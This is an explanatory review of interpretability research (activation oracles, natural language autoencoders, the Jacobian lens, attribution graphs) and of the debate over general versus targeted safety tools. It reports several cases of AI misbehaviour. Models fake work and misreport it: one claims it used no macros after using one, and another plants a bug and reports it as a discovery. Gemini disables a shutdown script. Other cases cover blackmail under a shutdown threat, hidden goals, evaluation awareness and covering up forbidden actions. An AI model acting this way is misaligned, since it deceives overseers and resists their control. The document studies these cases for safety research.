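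The researchers record an activation $v$ from the model under study and write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder token in front. After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activity $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the vector already there, so activations from different places have a similar strength when they are added. The oracle then answers the question as it would any other question.

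The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions given to the model, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In a third kind, which researchers can make from any text, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one H100 chip.

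One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku recovered 35% of the facts, while those for open models recovered about 14%.

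Using invented people helps rule out a shortcut in which the oracle reconstructs the prompt from the activation and answers from that. The prompt here contained only a name, so reconstructing it would not supply the answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists this shortcut among the reasons oracles are hard to evaluate, and proposes training them on better data and giving them activations from several layers at once.

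Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles don't provide mechanistic understanding. An oracle doesn't show which part of the activity led to its answer. It often guesses wrong, and it isn't trained to express doubt.

### Natural language autoencoders

With an oracle, researchers need to know what to ask, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got rid of the question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder with a short text in place of the list of features. One part, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the error

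$$\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The reconstruction error can be low even if the text is false or unreadable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After full training, paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

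The texts still contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The researchers found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Further training did not make false claims less common.

Researchers can also use an NLA to intervene in a new way, by editing its text. On the carrot couplet, the NLA's text for Claude Opus 4.6 at the newline mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt activations from the original and edited text, and added the difference to the model's activity. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the steering worked only about half the time.

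The team also returned to the model with the hidden goal. They gave an AI agent different tools and asked it to find out why the model misbehaved. An earlier Anthropic study had found that a sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text included the made-up documents. This time they trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text. Agents with the NLA could identify the goal without searching the model's training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model biases.

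The comparison is not quite even, because the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model and so had also been trained on the Oxford documents. Its reference to the study might have come from that training rather than from the activation. However, an NLA for a later layer never mentioned reward models, and Lindsey and colleagues had found no features for reward-model biases in later layers either, which suggests that the activation does matter. The source of the clue may not matter much to a developer auditing its own model.

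Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 tokens from each reply and checked whether any of the NLA texts for those tokens referred to a test. This happened in more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never openly mentioned a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, from two conversations about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. But on a blackmail test the method detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, so a low rate doesn't show that a model is unaware.

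NLAs also need about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that requires far fewer resources. It lists the words that a model's current activity makes it more likely to output, now or later.

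For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ would change the final layer's stream at that token and later ones ($t'$). They average the results over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's output weights then convert this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

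Averaging across texts distinguishes a general effect from one specific to a single text. Suppose one direction raises the score for "fake" by 2 in every text, and another raises it by 50 in one text out of 1,000 and has no effect in the rest. Their average effects are 2 and 0.05, so only the first direction represents "fake" in the lens.

The paper argues that these directions form a small shared workspace that the model uses to report on its thoughts and reason in several steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this workspace with the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for a set of outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

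In a blackmail test like the one given to Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 learns from a company's emails that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the share of replies that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model still refused on ethical grounds in the great majority of runs. These results agree with the system card's findings for the same model, although the directions came from a different method.

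The lens also revealed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score well on flawed reward models. But it covers only single-token concepts, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. According to the paper, well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the workspace.

Anthropic published a refinement, the J++ lens, in October 2026. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey found that some tokens add a lot of noise to the average, so they group similar activations at each layer and calculate a separate matrix for each group. They combine these matrices using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor results. They also filter out spurious words. The lens still uses one matrix per layer, and in their tests it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably.

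### Explaining particular incidents in 2026

Anthropic used these tools in 2026 to investigate odd behaviour during training, internal use and pre-release tests. Early versions of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, NLA texts referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply, and they later found such examples. This is the most convincing use of an NLA, because it led to a prediction about the training data that the researchers could check directly.

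In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active when the model read the question, and when it answered, it attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's. The NLA texts referred to deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive.

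A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview looked more like deliberate cheating. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a line to its program saying that it had not. NLA texts described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on this model, reports that the company also used a sparse autoencoder and identified the most influential features by gradient attribution, a derivative-based estimate like the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

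The Jacobian lens gave similar clues about Opus 4.6. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the point where the model changed course, and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text mentioned deception. Such words need careful interpretation, since the bug really was fake and a model could represent that fact without any particular intention to deceive.

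### Which tools did the work

| Study | Tool that provided the main clue | Use of attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine from a hint (2025) | Attribution graph | Showed the backward step |
| Hidden goal (2025) | Features of a CLT | Showed how the features affect replies |
| Evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Sparse autoencoder and pairs of prompts | None |
| Replies in the wrong language (2026) | NLA | None |
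| Ignored tool result (2026) | NLA | Checked the explanation |
| Blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 (2026) | Jacobian lens | None |

Attribution graphs provided the main clue only in the cosine study, where the researchers already had a good idea of the answer. One likely reason is that a graph explains one token, while an auditor often starts with a long transcript and no particular token in mind. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives another reason, which is that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is complex and doesn't "speak for itself".

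Dictionaries had a larger role. They supplied the features for the hidden-goal and Sonnet 4.5 studies, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used them to check whether the model's activity supported NLA texts. The newer tools still depend on such checks, because a fluent explanation can be wrong. These tools also show what is present at one point in the model without tracing how it got there. In the rigged sum, the NLA text suggested that Opus 4.6 had its own answer ready, but researchers needed a graph to compare how strongly the model attended to that answer and to the answer the tool returned.

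## The reasons given for building general tools or choosing specific targets

Attribution graphs provided the main clue in only one of those six safety studies, but Anthropic's two papers of March 2025 justify the method mainly as a way to do science, not to audit models for safety. Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues wanted a tool that shows what a model does without researchers having to decide beforehand what to look for. Google DeepMind's team later argued that researchers should instead pick a safety problem first and then use whatever method solves it. By December 2026 Anthropic's team had moved a long way toward this approach.

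### The microscope

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which lets a biologist see the organisms in pond water without having to guess what they are first. A feature dictionary learns its features without anyone naming them beforehand, which researchers call unsupervised learning, and the graph then shows which features influenced the answer. By contrast, someone who trains a probe to detect "Texas" in a model's activity must already suspect that Texas matters.

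This advantage is large only if thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than testing it, and Lindsey and colleagues believe that it usually is. The Dallas prompt is a weak example, since anyone could guess that Texas might be a step between Dallas and Austin. Haiku's refusals are a better example, because few people would have guessed that the mere presence of a conversation with an assistant pushes the model towards "can't answer". In the poetry study, the researchers started with the hypothesis that the model improvised, and the graph led them to a different one.

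They argue that training the transcoders is expensive but happens only once per model, after which each new prompt takes a few hours to study. This makes it practical for a researcher to follow up hunches that will probably lead nowhere.

The team also regards case studies as the best way to judge a tool. Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but nobody knows how low it has to be. If a case study turns up something unexpected and an intervention then confirms it, the tool has done what it was built to do. Case studies also show where the tool fails, which leads to better tools and then to new case studies. The team calls this cycle a "flywheel", and there is at least one good example of it. The 2025 graphs couldn't explain how Haiku picks 1945 from a list of years, so Kamath and colleagues extended the method to attention. A few months later, the harm-pressure study used the same kind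 of analysis to find out why Haiku picks the wrong option.

### Who chose the cases

Lindsey and colleagues admit that their published cases are a biased sample. The bias comes partly from their choice of subjects, several of which, such as hallucination, refusal and jailbreaks, were already familiar safety concerns. It also comes from the method, which gave satisfying insight in only about a quarter of their attempts and so largely determined which prompts they could say something about. Attempts were more likely to succeed when the prompt was short, when the behaviour came down to a single token, and when the interesting part happened outside the attention scores.

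The attribution-graph method relies on the assumption that a model's computation breaks down into a small number of active features whose effects add up, though researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts to look for, such as rabbits.

The bias does little harm to claims that a mechanism exists, but it matters much more for claims about how common one is. Suppose that half of a model's behaviours work through parallel paths of features and the other half mostly through attention. If graphs succeed on 45% of the first kind and 5% of the second, they succeed on 25% overall, and 90% of those successes show parallel paths. Someone who saw only the successes could conclude that parallel paths account for 90% of the model's behaviours, when they account for half.

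A researcher who gets an unreadable graph can try another prompt, but an auditor investigating an incident has to use the transcript in which it happened. That transcript may be thousands of tokens long, so the success rate on real incidents is probably lower than a quarter. To find out how useful a tool is to auditors, researchers have to choose the problems before they know whether the tool will work on them.

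### Google DeepMind starts from the problem

This is close to the argument of Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published on 1 December 2025. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda once shared that ambition, but Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

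The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and thinks it made serious tactical mistakes. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed a model's activity for a given sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but was never likely, and although the numbers improved, the researchers didn't know what a somewhat smaller error would make possible.

Google DeepMind's researchers learned more when they tried to use the autoencoders. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few understandable features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge. The researchers mention one counterexample, in which autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, but even there the autoencoders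 did worse on the English-only data.

Autoencoders were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as the features for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues identified. The team concluded that autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. It cut back its work on autoencoders because it thought the benefits were too small for the effort the field was putting in. It believes the same lessons probably apply to transcoders.

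The team now recommends that researchers first choose what it calls a North Star, a goal that would help advanced AI go well if achieved, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something complicated only if those fail.

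The post's main example is Anthropic's own work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind notes that after years of work on autoencoders, the best method was to steer the model with a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which required no deep understanding of the model. The example shows that simple steering can work better than a feature dictionary. The post also says Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the tests, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish this. In unsteered replies, the features for being tested barely predicted good behaviour.

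The team's investigation of shutdown resistance makes the case for simple methods more strongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not examine the model's internals. In a follow-up by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer prompt, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

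Google DeepMind also gives technical reasons for doubting that anyone will reverse-engineer a frontier model soon. The error in feature dictionaries shows no sign of disappearing, and it isn't just noise, because larger dictionaries keep revealing new concepts in what used to be error. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. An attribution graph explains a single token, but models now do much of their work over many steps, with random sampling at every token and calls to outside tools in between.

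The post still recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for researchers who already have trained transcoders and can easily make graphs.

### Curiosity with and without a deadline

In practice, the two companies' teams also differed less than their stated aims suggest. Google DeepMind describes Jack Lindsey's group of five at Anthropic as taking an interesting question, at the time, and trying features, probes and steering on it until something made sense. The group's work on evaluation awareness began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model blackmailed more, and the group concluded that they had found something.

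Lindsey thinks measurable tasks are useful as a final check but worries about relying on them during the research. In this case, optimising for the result would have spoiled it, because researchers who tune a steering vector until the model misbehaves learn very little about how the model behaves without the tests' influence. In another project, researchers spent a month or two investigating what the "Assistant" character in a language model is, without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction that seemed to represent the character, and only then thought of practical tests, such as whether holding the direction at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak.

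Nanda's team recommends limiting such exploration, ideally to two weeks, and then looking for a task that could show the insight is real. It exempts Lindsey's group because, it says, the group has unusually good judgment and early access to new frontier models, where almost any investigation may find something. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the advice hard to test, since the most successful example of exploration doesn't count against it.

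### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind post. Gao still wants to understand fully how neural networks work, partly because understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on when something goes wrong. He thinks the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful to the model. One example is his own team's work on training networks in which most of the weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain.

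The DeepMind researchers agree that there has been some progress on networks designed to be interpretable, but they see no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for frontier models. The disagreement is about whether that will happen, and a small, clean circuit in a specially trained network doesn't settle it.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more generally that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for using them. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them, and argued that researchers who must always justify their work by its likely impact may never attempt such work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can reduce the risk should generally prefer them.

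Google DeepMind's researchers had anticipated the first commenter's point and partly accept it. They disagree among themselves about how much undirected work the field needs, but they think the next researcher to choose a project should probably be more pragmatic, because curiosity already attracts too many people to basic science. They admit that they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

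*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability has drawbacks that reading a model's output doesn't. If researchers compare the two only by task results, the interpretability projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay's example is the natural language autoencoder, whose text can be false and can't be traced to a particular part of the model's activity. The essay says researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving task scores.

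A tool that explains very little about a model's mechanism can still help researchers learn why the model misbehaved. In the case of the replies in Russian, an NLA text suggested faulty training data, and the researchers then found some. The complaint about false text is fair, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make it themselves, but the choice it rests on is too stark.

### Understanding without a dictionary

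People on both sides of the dispute between tools and targets assume that general understanding requires first training something like a dictionary. Nick Cammarata challenged this assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and helped introduce the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks that they misread the evidence and that most neurons can be understood directly.

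He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of specific cars. If small networks save space by superposition, those neurons should have each combined more unrelated concepts.

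Cammarata attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new functions from its original one during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then responded to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides do a single job, if closely connected variations count as part of it. Roughly 7% do two connected jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He had earlier led a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

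Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed. Mowshowitz considers the work important but overhyped, and quotes an observer who noticed that the wildest praise came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, called it fine. The result also doesn't affect the toy models of 2022, since Cammarata claims only that superposition was the wrong explanation for real networks.

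Knowing what each neuron does would not explain how neurons combine to produce an answer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) begin to address this by grouping the small circuits around a neuron into "modes", or different uses of the same neuron. One neuron, for example, usually concerns Colorado but in rare cases concerns tornadoes. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

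### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's team originally planned to concentrate on superposition to give later research a foundation, and to leave problems such as scale until afterwards, as Olah (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams*. Looking back on this agenda on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey described it as an attempt to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact, and attribution graphs closely fit his description.

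Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities changed substantially over the previous year. The team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation in production, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

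One reason for the change is a growing worry about monitorability, or how well people can catch problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers need ways to inspect their internal activity directly.

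Another reason is that there are now more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic wants to find out what caused such incidents and explain them to the public. This often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its surroundings led it to act. Lindsey considers both natural questions for interpretability.

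The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment, as part of its continuing basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. It is still pursuing these general questions, but no longer treats full decomposition as the main way to answer them. It is adding research that describes a model's thinking at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

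Anthropic's reasons partly conflict with Google DeepMind's, although both teams ended up closer to practical problems. Nanda's team was impressed by how far it could get by reading a model's reasoning, as in the shutdown case. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable. If he is right, the simplest methods will fail more often, and by DeepMind's rule researchers should then turn to more complicated ones.

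### Whether researchers can guess the answer

A general tool is more useful when it finds things people could not have thought of without it. People could have thought of several of the behaviours in the earlier sections without such a tool. Researchers suspected the Texas step and the backward reasoning from a hint before they computed the graphs. They also found the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests, which requires only knowing to study refusal.

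The planned rhyme and the entity features are evidence for building general tools. So is Anthropic's small test on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which directions made from a few contrasting examples mostly failed to capture what dictionary features captured.

The hidden-goal experiments should be the fairest test, because in the original version the investigators didn't know the goal. Google DeepMind praises this design but points out that the investigators had the training data, which included a small share of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search. A developer might have no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents with an NLA, which found the goal without searching the data. This is better evidence for unsupervised tools, although the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model.

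The evidence favours DeepMind's division of labour, in which researchers use unsupervised tools to find a hypothesis and targeted methods to test and use it. Researchers still disagree about how often the important hypotheses are ones that nobody would think of. Reading a model's written reasoning can also turn up unexpected hypotheses with little effort, so the need for unsupervised tools will partly depend on how much of their reasoning models continue to write down.

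### Whether the tools repay their cost

Let $T$ be the cost of training a general tool for one model, $g$ the cost of one attempt to explain a behaviour with it, and $p$ the share of attempts that succeed. Each explained behaviour then costs $g/p$ on average, on top of the training. If a method made for the purpose explains one behaviour at a cost of $b$, the general tool is cheaper once the number $n$ of explained behaviours satisfies

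$$n > \frac{T}{b - g/p}$$

provided that $b$ is larger than $g/p$. Take invented costs of $T = 400$, $g = 3$ and $b = 40$, with the success rate of a quarter that Lindsey and colleagues report. Each explanation costs 12 with the tool and 40 without it, so the tool pays for itself from the 15th explained behaviour onwards. If a simple pair of prompts brings $b$ down to 10, the tool never pays, however many behaviours the researchers study.

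Anthropic's 2025 argument therefore depends on targeted studies being slow. They often were when researchers had to trace circuits by hand, but DeepMind's examples suggest that they now take much less work for many safety questions. A general tool also has to be trained again for every new model, so when a company releases models quickly, there is less time for the tool to save enough work to justify the training. But the formula gives every explanation equal value. A tool that leads to one important discovery nobody would otherwise have made could be worth building even if targeted studies take less work for every routine question.

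Using neurons would remove most of $T$. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working at Anthropic, tested what researchers lose by using neurons. They chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at the texts that activate each neuron and what it adds to the output, then used these neurons, without further training, to detect harmful text and steer the models.

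The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into the models and hidden. This comparison requires access to the model from before fine-tuning, which a developer has but an outsider may not.

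These results weaken the argument for training a dictionary just to detect or steer a known behaviour. They matter less for attribution graphs, since neither detection nor steering requires tracing how one feature leads to another. But researchers can also trace circuits through neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, so a general tool that takes less compute may be possible. It would also avoid some of the errors that transcoders introduce.

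### When AI systems do the research

In 2025, people did much of the work needed to produce an attribution graph, and AI agents now do comparable work. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and the researchers then tested whether the descriptions predicted when a neuron activates. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent select neurons for some of their tests. Cammarata wants to use agents on a much larger scale, to run experiments on a network's neurons and circuits and check proposed explanations.

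Cheaper labour can strengthen or weaken the case for general tools. In the invented example, suppose agents cut the cost of every study to a tenth but not the cost of training the tool, which is mostly computing. An explanation then costs 1.2 with the tool and 4 without it, so the tool pays for itself after 143 explained behaviours instead of 15. But agents can also carry out far more studies, so a developer might reach 143 quickly. Which effect is larger depends on how many behaviours are worth explaining.

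Agents could also change how researchers arrive at hypotheses. If an agent can test thousands of guesses in a day, the quality of each guess matters less, and a tool that suggests promising ones loses some of its advantage. This works only when tests are quick and give clear results. Researchers can easily check whether a Texas feature affects a model's answer of "Austin", but not whether the model has a goal it would deny having.

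In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training an AI system to answer questions of the second kind. His organisation, Transluce, plans to train it on many varied experiments on another model, the subject, and then on oversight tasks with answers that researchers can verify. Someone could then ask the system whether the subject deliberately underperforms in some situations, or whether the subject's written reasoning determines its answers. The system would turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it.

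This would be a general tool, very expensive to train, built to answer specific safety questions, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side of the dispute. It was still a plan when Steinhardt published it in July 2026. He lists justified trust as one of the requirements, and it may be the hardest to meet. Verified tasks can show that the system is right when people already know the answer, but its users will mostly want to ask about cases where they don't.
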